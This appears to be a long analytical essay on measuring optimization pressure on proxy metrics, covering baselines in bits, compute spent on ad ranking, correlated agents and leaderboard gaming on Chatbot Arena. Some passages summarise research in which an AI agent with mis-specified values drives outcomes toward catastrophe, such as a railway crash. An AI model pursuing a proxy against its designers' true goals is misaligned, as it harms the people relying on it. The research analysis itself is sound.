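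Giving up condition 6 means that a national figure can be well below the average of its regional figures, even when both are calculated correctly. For example, two regions of equal size both have a baseline pass rate of 50%. If one rises to 90% and the other doesn't change, their values are 0.74 and 0 bits, which average 0.37. The national pass rate is then 70%, which gives 0.13 bits, about a third of the regional average.

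Within one society and with one baseline, counting bits cannot reveal optimization pressure that the metric does not already show. Once the baseline and the metric are fixed, Garrabrant's measure depends on the new distribution only through its average, and it rises whenever that average rises. Plotting against this measure instead of the gain in the metric therefore stretches some parts of the curve and squeezes others, but keeps the points in the same order. The same holds for Yudkowsky's bits when the outcome is a single number, except that two outcomes tie if the baseline puts no probability between them. Bits could still help in comparing different metrics or societies, which otherwise have no common unit, but that comparison depends entirely on their baselines.

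### Objections to the baseline

One complaint is that the number of bits depends on what the observer knows. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader objected that the more an observer knows about how an agent works, the less its results should surprise them, so to someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. Alex Altair, who works on formal definitions of optimization, replied that surprise should be measured under the assumption that no optimizer is present, which the observer doesn't have to believe. Another reader still found it strange that a fact about the world should depend on probabilities, which describe somebody's knowledge.

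This disagreement affects how analysts measure optimization in a school system. An analyst who knows that a district's families have grown richer will expect higher scores even without an incentive, and so will count fewer bits than an analyst who doesn't know. Altair's reply defends the definition well, but the two analysts will get the same number only if they first agree on which facts to include in the baseline.

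They also need a description of the world with the optimizer removed. Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) argues that an observer must draw a boundary around an agent before "forgetting" it, which already requires some way of detecting agents. Altair answered that people do this all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, he imagines what a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski agreed that people can do it but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version. The boundary is especially hard to draw for test scores. Removing the ministry's bonuses is simple enough, but it is unclear whether to remove the tutors and practice papers that exist partly because of them.

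Bits also don't measure how hard an outcome was to reach. One reader imagined two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. A better baseline helps a little, because it can account for a taco being more likely in Berkeley than in a desert, so getting one in the desert counts for more. But the same reader said that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem".

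A reader of Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) argued by example that a harder task can count for fewer bits. One task is to output 10 million binary digits in which every digit matches its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. Another task is to output 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, yet the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is harder for someone who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes. He said it looks easy because a human reader finds the short program without noticing any effort.

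This reply preserves the definition, but it also shows that bits measure how difficult a result is to reach by blind search, which is not how teachers and principals search.

A high bit count doesn't prove that anyone was optimizing. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared it to a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. If every real optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though a result at least that high would occur only about one time in a thousand without one.

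### Choosing a baseline for a society

Yudkowsky offered the definition as an ideal to approximate and did not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems. How close an approximation can get depends on how sensitive the count is to the baseline.

Suppose a metric now stands at 130. The table shows the count under four invented baselines. The last has the same mean and standard deviation as the first, but extreme values are more common in it. (It is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled.)

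| Baseline mean | Standard deviation | Shape | Chance of 130 or more | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | normal | 1 in 741 | 9.5 |
| 115 | 10 | normal | 1 in 15 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 15 | normal | 1 in 44 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10 | heavy-tailed | 1 in 144 | 7.2 |

Moving the baseline mean halfway to the observed value removes well over half of the bits. Changing only how often extreme values occur in the baseline removes more than two bits, and few real datasets are large enough to determine that frequency.

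The baseline can be a past year. Publishers of national tests for American schools long used this kind of baseline, comparing pupils with a sample tested some years earlier. In 1987, Friends for Education, a group led by the West Virginia physician John Jacob Cannell, surveyed all 50 states and found none below the publishers' "national norm" at elementary level on any of the six major tests. According to Education Week (1987), the group estimated that 90% of districts and 70% of pupils were above average.

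Cannell accused the publishers of setting the norms artificially low. Education Week (1988) reported the publishers' reply that pupils had really improved since the norms were set. ASCD's *The New Mythology About the Status of U.S. Schools* later judged that gains on many elementary tests probably came as much from teaching to the test as from genuine improvement. Norms set too low are a faulty baseline, genuine improvement is a gain in the target, and teaching to the test produces a gain in the proxy alone. A count of bits measured from the old norms would combine all three into one number.

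**A region without the incentive.** Comparing two regions in the same year avoids some of this, because both go through the same recessions and changes of fashion in teaching. This is a larger version of Altair's comparison with a typical person, and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* likewise suggests measuring against a "reference agent". But a government may adopt an incentive because its scores were already low, which makes the comparison region's baseline too high. And if publishers sell the same practice papers on both sides of the border, the region without the incentive is also under some pressure.

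Researchers use **random choice** as a baseline for single agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses uniformly at random. For an agent that chooses between two directions and heads towards some cheese 80% of the time, the difference is about 0.28 bits per choice.

Using random choice as the baseline for a test gives very large numbers of bits. On a test of 40 questions with four options each, a pupil who guesses will get about 10 right, while a pupil who gets 30 right has achieved about 34 bits. Most of that reflects ordinary schooling and would be there without any incentive. A perfect paper scores 80 bits, and adding a fifth option to every question raises this to 93, although the pupil knows no more than before.

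For a whole society, the baseline depends on who is assumed to act at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its baseline the best result that an "uninformed" policy can achieve, meaning one that contains no information about either the environment or the designer's goals. A humanoid robot with such a policy falls over and stays down. In the paper's other example, a coding agent joins the staff of an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will probably do little harm because the human managers keep the grid running, so the baseline is roughly the value of current practice. But if every teacher, cleaner and bus driver acted at random, no school would open, and any functioning school would appear extremely optimized relative to that baseline.

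### The baseline and the shape of the curve

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines optimizing power as a number k. At k = 0 the initial distribution is unchanged, and as k grows, the agent's outcomes concentrate on whatever it values most. This definition orders situations but doesn't fix a scale, since even an agent that jumps to its favourite outcome at any k above zero satisfies it. One smoother version multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by e^(k × value), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

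In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent has the same values, except that it values the crash at 1. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the average human value under the smoother version starts at 0.5 and falls as soon as k rises. If the crash instead has an initial probability of one in a thousand and the other settings are equally likely, the average human value starts at 0.67, peaks at about 0.88 near k = 17, and falls to 0.62 by k = 50.

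The agent has the same goal in both cases, and both curves eventually approach zero, but only the second has a hump. Cross and colleagues define a catastrophic goal by what happens in the limit of unlimited power, for every initial distribution that gives each outcome some chance. Their results about such goals therefore need no particular baseline, but determining whether a society has passed its peak requires one.

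### One society, many schools

A country has only one history, so analysts have to take the baseline distribution from smaller units such as schools, firms or web pages. The choice of unit can greatly change the number of bits.

Suppose pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the average rises by 3 points. It is common for a single pupil to score 3 points above the old average, so this counts as only 1.4 bits. If pupils' scores are independent, the average of 100 pupils has a standard deviation of only 1, so the same 3 points count as 9.5 bits for a school of that size. Pupils at one school have similar backgrounds and share teachers, so a realistic figure would be between the two.

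Cannell's survey gives an even wider range. If 70% of pupils scored above the old average, and scores were normally distributed with an unchanged spread, the average had risen by about half a standard deviation. The KL divergence from the old distribution is then about 0.2 bits per pupil. If we count by state instead, and each state independently had an even chance of beating the norm, the chance that all 50 did so corresponds to 50 bits. If the states always rose and fell together, with the same even chance, the count would be 1 bit.

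Bits add up across units only when the units are independent, and units that pursue the same metric rarely are. Yudkowsky noticed a related puzzle with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did a single piece of optimization when they built it, but the program has to search for good moves in every game. A ministry that writes one successful revision guide for 5,000 schools is like the programmers. Adding up each school's gain separately would count the ministry's work 5,000 times.

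The number of units also limits how many bits anyone can observe. To estimate a chance of 1 in 741 directly, an analyst needs at least several hundred baseline observations, and preferably several thousand. With N independent units, the rarest observable result has a frequency of 1 in N, or log₂ N bits. The limit is about 5.6 bits for 50 states and 10 bits for 1,000 schools. Any higher figure depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail, like the one that separated 9.5 bits from 7.2 in the table. A billion web pages would raise the limit to 30 bits if they were independent, but many pages copy successful ones, so there are fewer independent observations than pages.

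## Computing power spent on the metric

Measured by computing power, optimization pressure is the number of arithmetic operations that machines perform, over a stated period, to choose actions for their effect on one named metric. Engineers count these in FLOPs (floating-point operations). This measure doesn't need the unobservable baseline that a count of bits depends on, because a company can log the operations its machines perform.

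This definition leaves out most computing. When Facebook predicts which of several hundred ads a user is most likely to click, that computing counts as spent on the click rate. Streaming the video next to the ad doesn't count, and neither does training a chatbot. A country's total AI computing is therefore a poor guide to the pressure on any one metric.

### Training, running and experimentation

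The relevant operations come from three activities. Training fits a model to past behaviour so that it can predict clicks or purchases. Running the model applies it to each user and each candidate ad. Experimentation trains and compares trial models, many of which never reach users.

The split matters because running a model can use more computing power than training it. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks ads at Meta. A large model summarizes each user's history in advance, using more than 45 times as many operations on that history as the small model that ranks ads on request. Two of the large models tested needed about 12 billion operations per example, and a standard training run used 30 billion examples. Training therefore took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about three times as many if the 12 billion excludes the step that adjusts the model. The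 small model serves trillions of requests a day. If it performs a forty-fifth of 12 billion operations on each, one trillion requests take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. On these rough assumptions, a few days of ranking use more operations than the training run.

The computing power spent on experiments is harder to count, and it can fall while results improve. When Meta (2025) introduced GEM, its main advertising model, it reported that small variants requiring little computing power support over half of all experiments. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, 2026) describes software that replaces exhaustive searches for a good model design with a few informative trial runs.

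Computing power is also hard to divide among metrics when one model serves several of them. GEM passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models, some of which predict clicks and others purchases. Someone has to decide how much of GEM's training to attribute to each metric, because counting the operations doesn't determine the split.

### What more computing buys

Advertising is the best-documented case. Two Meta papers from 2024 are early examples of the research. *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, by Zhai, Liao and colleagues, described recommendation models with trillions of parameters. *Wukong* reported a regular relation between computing power and accuracy, called a scaling law, across a hundredfold range of computing power.

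Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy by normalized entropy. This is the model's average prediction error divided by the error of a forecaster who knows only the overall response rate, so a score of 1 means the model has learned nothing useful about individual users. They fitted the change in this score to

ΔNE = −α log₁₀ C + β,

where C is computing and α is the improvement, in percent, from each tenfold increase. Their estimates of α ranged from about 0.09 to 0.27. Part of that range comes from what they counted as computing. For the depth of the small ranking model, α was 0.200 against all the model's operations but 0.106 against only those that process user histories.

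These small improvements can have large commercial effects. When Meta deployed the system, normalized entropy fell by about 0.25% and conversions, such as purchases after seeing an ad, rose by 4.3% on Facebook Feed and Reels.

*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) isolates the effect of computing on revenue more directly, through online tests that changed one setting at a time. Increasing the model from 0.03 to 0.32 billion parameters raised the revenue lift from 2.13% to 4.43%. A separate test kept the model fixed and widened its search for ads from 128 candidates at a time to 1,024, which raised the lift from 2.33% to 4.21%. In both tests, the lift grew by a little over 2 percentage points per tenfold increase in the setting, although parameters and search width are only proxies for the number of computing operations.

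Companies also announce larger gains that combine computing with other changes:

- Meta credited GEM with 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025.
- Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports cumulative gains of 6% in conversions on Instagram, and 3% in conversions and 3.5% in ad clicks on Facebook.
- Meta (2026), on its July earnings call, reported 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook from several model improvements together.

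On the same call, Meta said that time spent watching video on Facebook had risen 9% in a year, but it didn't relate that figure to an amount of computing. Its largest single improvement to Reels ranking, which combined faster processing with a new design, raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

All these figures are for proxy metrics. None of the tests measured whether people were glad they had bought the product or watched the video, so a divergence curve drawn from them would lack data on the target.

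### The same return on two scales

Suppose a company scales up a model like the large one in *LLaTTE*, with α = 0.1. Xiong and colleagues found that about half of the large model's improvement carried over to the small model that ranks the ads, so each tenfold increase in computing power would lower the small model's error by 0.05%. If the ratio of added conversions to reduced error is the same as in Meta's deployment, conversions would rise by about 0.86%.

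| Computing (start = 1) | Position on a linear axis | Position on a logarithmic axis | Extra conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 33% | 0.86% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 67% | 1.72% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 2.58% |

The linear plot rises steeply and then nearly levels off, with two thirds of the gain in the first tenth of the axis. On the logarithmic axis, the same points form a straight line. Meta is describing a straight line on a logarithmic axis when it writes that its scaling law "shows no signs of saturation". Someone paying for each additional operation would see sharply diminishing returns in the same data.

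Researchers often call this relation a power law, meaning that error is proportional to computing raised to a small negative power. Over the range in the table, a power law and a logarithm give almost the same results. A power law that lowers error by 0.1% for the first tenfold increase in computing lowers it by 0.2997% after three such increases, compared with 0.3% for the logarithm. Xiong and colleagues treat 0.02% as the smallest meaningful difference, so an experiment of this kind couldn't show which formula fits better.

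The weakest step in the example is the conversion from prediction error to sales. Across 34 revisions to Meta's advertising models, Landy reports an average error reduction of 0.66% but a cumulative online lift of 0.36%. *LLaTTE* reports a lift of 4.3%, more than ten times as large, from a smaller reduction in error. The two online figures may measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to use one conversion rate for every model.

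### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces more optimization pressure. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) compares two ways of enlarging an advertising model from 0.16 to about 0.5 billion parameters. Making the existing design bigger raised revenue by 0.53% and cut throughput, the number of requests the system could handle per second, to 33% of its original level. A set of more careful changes raised revenue by 1.41% and kept throughput at 85%. If throughput reflects computing per request, the first model used about 3 times as much computing per request as the original and the second about 1.2 times. Measuring pressure by compute would then rank the first model well above the second, although it raised revenue less.

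Xiong and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. A shallow, wide model used 1.9 billion operations on user histories and lowered error by 0.08%, while a deeper, narrower one used 1.2 billion and lowered it by 0.17%.

A common correction is to multiply computing by an efficiency factor and plot the result as "effective compute". If a new algorithm needs a quarter of the operations for any given result, each operation counts as four, and a logarithmic curve shifts sideways by a fixed distance. But no single factor works when an improvement makes the curve steeper. Meta said that changes to GEM in the third quarter of 2025 doubled the benefit from adding a given amount of data and computing. If the slope of a logarithmic curve doubles, 10 times the starting compute gives the result that previously required 100 times, and 100 times gives the result that required 10,000 times. The efficiency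 factor is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) suggests that such corrections can at least be estimated. Across more than 40 changes to recommendation models, their training methods and their data, a power law fitted every scaling curve closely, with different coefficients for different changes. An analyst could therefore estimate the correction for each change from a few training runs, but would have to repeat the work whenever the algorithm changed.

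Even a perfect correction for efficiency would change what the axis measures. The efficiency factor comes from comparing results, so multiplying operations by it turns a measure of input into something close to a measure of results. If those results are gains in the proxy metric itself, the definition of the axis again partly determines the proxy's curve.

A count of chips has to be corrected for how fully the chips are used. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), the operations used to train GEM grew fourfold in twelve months, while the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that training used doubled, to between 20% and 25%. The capacity assigned to training therefore only needed to double, and an axis based on chips would have shown a twofold increase instead of a fourfold one. Other savings reduce the number of operations. GEM's engineers stopped comparing every event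 in a user's history with every other and compared events only within blocks of 64. For a history of 10,000 events, that cuts the comparisons from 100 million to 640,000, and Meta reports no loss of quality.

### Computing that pushes the other way

Platforms also use computing power for spam filters and fraud detection. A filter that removes fake clicks lowers the click count and brings it closer to measuring real interest, so counting the filter's operations as pressure to raise clicks would be a mistake.

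Subtracting the computing used to counter pressure on a metric from the computing used to apply it doesn't give the net pressure either. Suppose a spammer uses one unit of computing to write posts that attract clicks, and the platform uses ten units to run a filter that detects them. The difference is −9, but the platform doesn't have negative pressure on clicks. The spammer's contribution falls to zero if the filter catches everything, and by half if it catches half. The result depends on how well the filter works, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

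Offensive and defensive computing are often the same operations. Meta said in July 2026 that a language model analyses every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for features such as topic and tone. The results can feed into ranking and recommendations, which raise engagement, and into the enforcement of content policy, which removes some engaging posts. Counting the two kinds separately would therefore mean dividing a single calculation between them. Reporting offensive, defensive and shared computing as three figures is cleaner, but it does not produce the single number an axis requires.

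### What companies publish

Outsiders can see how much companies spend but rarely what they use the computing for. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in a year. That total includes data centres for language models and personal agents as well as advertising. When asked about the split in July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said only that a "substantial amount" of computing goes towards training models, with the rest spread across products.

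Advertising may also receive less computing power than it could use. Zuckerberg told investors on a call in October 2025 that the core business could "profitably use much more compute" (Meta, 2025). Running costs are another limit. When Meta introduced a new ranking model in March 2026, it described a trade-off between complexity, response time and cost (Meta, 2026). Almost all growth in the company's total computing power could therefore go to other products, leaving the pressure on ad clicks unchanged.

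Technical publications mostly give ratios, such as four times the training operations or 45 times the computing of another model. Readers can use a series of these ratios to rank one company's years by computing used, but not to compare two companies, let alone add up all the computing that an economy devotes to clicks.

### Information instead of operations

Marklund and colleagues suggest a quantity that might avoid some of these problems, the amount of information the agent acquires about its environment. They interpret early stopping, which ends training before the proxy reaches its maximum, and regularization, such as a KL penalty, as limits on that amount. The horizontal axis would then show information, and an operation would count only if the agent learned something from it.

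Their main theorem concerns a different quantity, the information that a proxy contains about the designer's true goal. To guarantee a safe result from a fully capable agent, that information must be at least

KL(v ‖ u) / a.

Here v is the lowest acceptable value of the result, and u is roughly the value an agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated goal. The KL divergence is between two yes-or-no variables whose probabilities of "yes" are v and u. A capable agent has some chance of being able to bring about each outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and the divisor a is the largest of these chances. A small a raises the requirement because the proxy must rank many fallback outcomes correctly. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent. A second version relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes.

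With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and a = one in a million (invented values), the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. Lowering u to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises it to about 21 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent needing terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The true requirement could be that large, since their formula gives only a lower bound. But the bound itself is that large only if u or a is extraordinarily small, and nobody has measured either for a real agent.

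Another theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns optimization pressure itself, defined as λ, the weight on the proxy relative to a penalty for moving away from an uninformed policy. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better result than no optimization, however few bits the designer can communicate. The theorem proves that such a pair exists but doesn't show how to find it.

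The link between λ and information is an interpretation, though a standard inequality supports it. The average KL divergence from a fixed starting policy is always at least as large as the information that the agent's choices contain about its environment, so limiting the divergence also limits the information.

An advertising company could estimate part of this information from records it already keeps. In an invented example, 1% of ads lead to a purchase, so each response contains about 0.081 bits of uncertainty, and a model with a normalized entropy of 0.80 removes a fifth of that, or 0.016 bits per ad. Lowering normalized entropy by 0.25%, as in Meta's deployment, would remove another 0.00016 bits per ad, an increase of 1%. At the same purchase rate, the responses in 30 billion training examples contain at most 2.4 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes, which limits what a model can learn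 from them.

This estimate includes gains from better algorithms and excludes wasted operations. But it covers only how well the company predicts responses to ads like those it has already shown, and leaves out what its staff know about regulators, rivals or ways to change people's habits. Outsiders couldn't calculate even this part from the published results, because *LLaTTE* reports changes in normalized entropy relative to a baseline without disclosing the baseline's level.

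## The number of agents optimizing the metric

Outsiders who cannot see how much computing power a company uses can sometimes count its attempts to raise a metric. A count of agents or attempts is easy to read and needs no baseline distribution, so it is an attractive choice for the horizontal axis. But adding agents can have several effects. More agents try more variants, so the best variant scores higher. Agents that think alike try fewer distinct variants than their number suggests. Agents that compete for one prize adjust their effort to the number of rivals.

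Counting agents requires a rule for what one agent is. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines an agent by a private memory that persists from one turn to the next. Under this definition, a critic is an agent if it keeps notes between calls and a component if it starts fresh each time. Some systems add and retire agents during a run, so their number of agents changes. To measure how widely a system searches, it is more useful to count the separate attempts that someone scores and compares. If nobody learns from earlier scores, one agent that submits 1,000 variants searches as widely as 1,000 agents that submit one each.

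### The best of N attempts

Suppose N teachers each try a different lesson plan, and every school then copies the plan with the highest test scores. This is best-of-n selection across a society, and the laboratory formula for converting draws into KL divergence applies as long as the attempts are independent. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that the highest of the N scores is less than x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single score. The mean of this distribution is the expected highest score.

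The table splits this score into target and noise for the simple case from earlier, where the proxy is the target plus noise with the same variance. All values are in standard deviations of the proxy.

| Attempts N | Expected highest score | Part from the target | Part from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

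The last column is the divergence, which grows slowly with N. Going from ten attempts to a million only triples the highest score. Doubling the number of attempts adds 0.19 at N = 1,000 and 0.14 at N = 1,000,000.

The even split comes from the equal variances. If real differences account for 90% of the variance in scores, they account for 90% of the gain from selection. If there are no real differences, the whole gain is luck. (With heavy-tailed errors, the noise can take a growing share as N rises.)

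In finance, the best result among many trials can be almost entirely luck. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014) describes analysts who test millions of investment strategies on past data and tend to report only the successes. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that return. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but an estimate from five years of data has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The best of 1,000 worthless strategies would show a ratio of about 1.5, and the best of a million about 2.2. The "deflated" ratio corrects for the number of trials, so it can be calculated only if someone recorded the failures.

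### Copies of one model

A company can run a million copies of one model, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents based on the same language model trade in a simulated market, betting on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation ρ between two agents' errors averaged 0.70. They converted it into an effective number of independent forecasters,

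N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which gives about 1.4 for the ten agents. The figure barely changed between 5 and 40 agents, and the ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. As N grows, the formula approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies it to repeated positive results from one AI system and notes that even a correlation of 0.1 caps the effective number at about ten.

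That formula applies to pooling, which averages judgments. A search keeps only the best attempt, so it needs a different effective number. *The random analyst* (2026) models each attempt's score as the sum of a shared part, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and an individual part. The shared part is the same for every attempt, so choosing among attempts cannot exploit it. The expected highest score is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the attempts were independent. The effective number of searchers can then be defined as the number of independent attempts with the same expected highest score. For a million copies, the two effective numbers differ greatly.

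| Correlation ρ | Effective number when pooling | Effective number when searching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | about 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | about 160 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | about 10 |

The search number grows without limit as copies are added. At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand copies count as about 16 independent searchers and a million as about 160. Correlation also makes the outcome less predictable. The best score from a million attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.25 if the attempts are independent and about 0.7 if ρ = 0.5, because the part the copies share raises or lowers all their scores together.

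Correlations depend on how developers train and run the models. Begin and colleagues found that preference optimization, which trains a model on people's choices between answers, raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. Sampling more randomly and giving the agents different roles each lowered it. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, which gives an effective number of 2.2.

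*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. Part of the difference may come from the method. Begin and colleagues compared right and wrong answers, while the later figures are based on the gap between each forecast and the outcome. When an event surprises everyone, all forecasters err in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that measured similarity depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. An effective number of agents therefore needs a baseline for independence, unlike a plain count.

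These correlations also describe forecast errors, not the scores of attempts to raise a metric. The search figures for ρ = 0.7 are an illustration, not an estimate for any real population of agents.

### How rivals change their effort

Search calculations take each agent's effort as given, but rivals respond to one another. A standard model from the economist Gordon Tullock treats a contest as a lottery in which effort buys tickets. N identical contestants compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A contestant that puts in effort x when the total is X can expect a net gain of Vx/X − x. More effort stops paying when V(X − x)/X² = 1. Since the contestants are identical, X = Nx, and so

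x = V(N − 1)/N² and X = V(N − 1)/N.

Two contestants together put in effort worth half the prize, ten put in 90% of its value, and a million put in almost all of it. Each contestant's effort falls from 25% of the prize to 9% and then to about a millionth. Going from ten contestants to a million raises total effort by only a ninth, while doubling the prize doubles total effort.

The results differ if the contestant that puts in the most effort always wins. The combined effort of identical contestants then equals the full value of the prize on average, whether there are two or a million. If they all follow the same strategy, the average highest individual effort falls as the field grows, from two thirds of the prize's value with two contestants to about half with many.

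How much of this effort is wasted depends on what it produces. If it raises only the proxy, all of it is wasted, so many competing agents can together use up nearly the whole value of the prize. If half of the effort also improves the target, only the other half is wasted.

These results assume a single fixed prize. If a ministry instead pays a bonus to every school above a set score, one school's success doesn't reduce another's chance of a bonus, and total effort grows in proportion to the number of schools. Estimating total effort from the number of agents therefore also requires knowing how prizes are awarded.

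Total effort can change a great deal even when the number of contestants stays the same. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth V, and one acquires an AI tool that cuts its cost of effort to a quarter. In Tullock's model, total effort rises from 0.5V to 0.8V, while total spending falls from 0.5V to 0.32V, because the weaker side has less reason to try and the stronger side can win more cheaply. If the other contestant then acquires the tool too, spending returns to 0.5V and effort reaches 2V. The model leaves out changes in the *kind* of effort, such as those that appear when developers train language models to compete for an audience.

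### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Machine learning leaderboards are a good place to test these ideas because researchers can often count the attempts. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings, and a model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating it. The rating is the proxy metric for the target, a model's general quality.

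In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for vision models. A company that tests variants in private can publish the best one and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

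"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated the advantage of testing several variants and keeping the best. With true ratings averaging 1,200, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above that average. The paper's summary of the simulation instead gives about 100 points from ten variants. By the expected-maximum calculation, the first result implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants and the second about 65. The estimated advantage clearly depends on the assumed spread. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, made this its main objection and called the variance "arbitrarily chosen".

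In an appendix, Singh and colleagues separate luck from real differences. After 3,000 votes, the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. They calculate that if a company tests 50 identical variants, the best will gain 17.7 points by luck. Their approximation for the expected maximum, √(2 ln N), is always too high. The exact value gives 14.3 points, close to the roughly 11 that Arena found in its own simulation. For 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the gain from luck would be about 13 points.

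They disagree about variants whose true ratings differ. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix gives a gain of about 56 points from choosing the best of 50 variants, and counts the whole gain as bias. The exact expected maximum is 47 points, of which about 43 come from real differences in rating and only 4 from luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects to combining real differences with luck and argues that finding the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

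That objection is sound if the target is winning votes on Chatbot Arena, but a variant can win more votes without being better in general. Singh and colleagues varied the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not show a gain on the live leaderboard. The result still shows that training can raise one score substantially without raising another.

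Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. With margins of about 20 points each, identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. Even so, anyone who could choose which of the two scores to publish could gain several places by publishing the higher one.

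This kind of luck fades as new votes arrive. If a rating combines 3,000 test votes with 3,000 fresh ones, half of the lucky gain disappears. Arena said it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

### Why thousands of attempts often did little harm

Older evidence from public competitions had suggested that repeated attempts at the same test did little to inflate scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each extra point on the old tests corresponded to 1.1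 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Later models also lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If repeated attempts had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their designers had had more chances to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

The same year, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, which splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part while they compete, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. The two scores matched closely in most competitions, including one with more than 35,000 submissions. Even among the best entries, they typically differed by less than one percentage point.

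Later evidence is mostly similar. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance. On a document search benchmark, *MS MARCO* (2021) estimates that the top public entry would rank third or fourth on private queries, but with only 45 private queries, chance alone could move it a few places.

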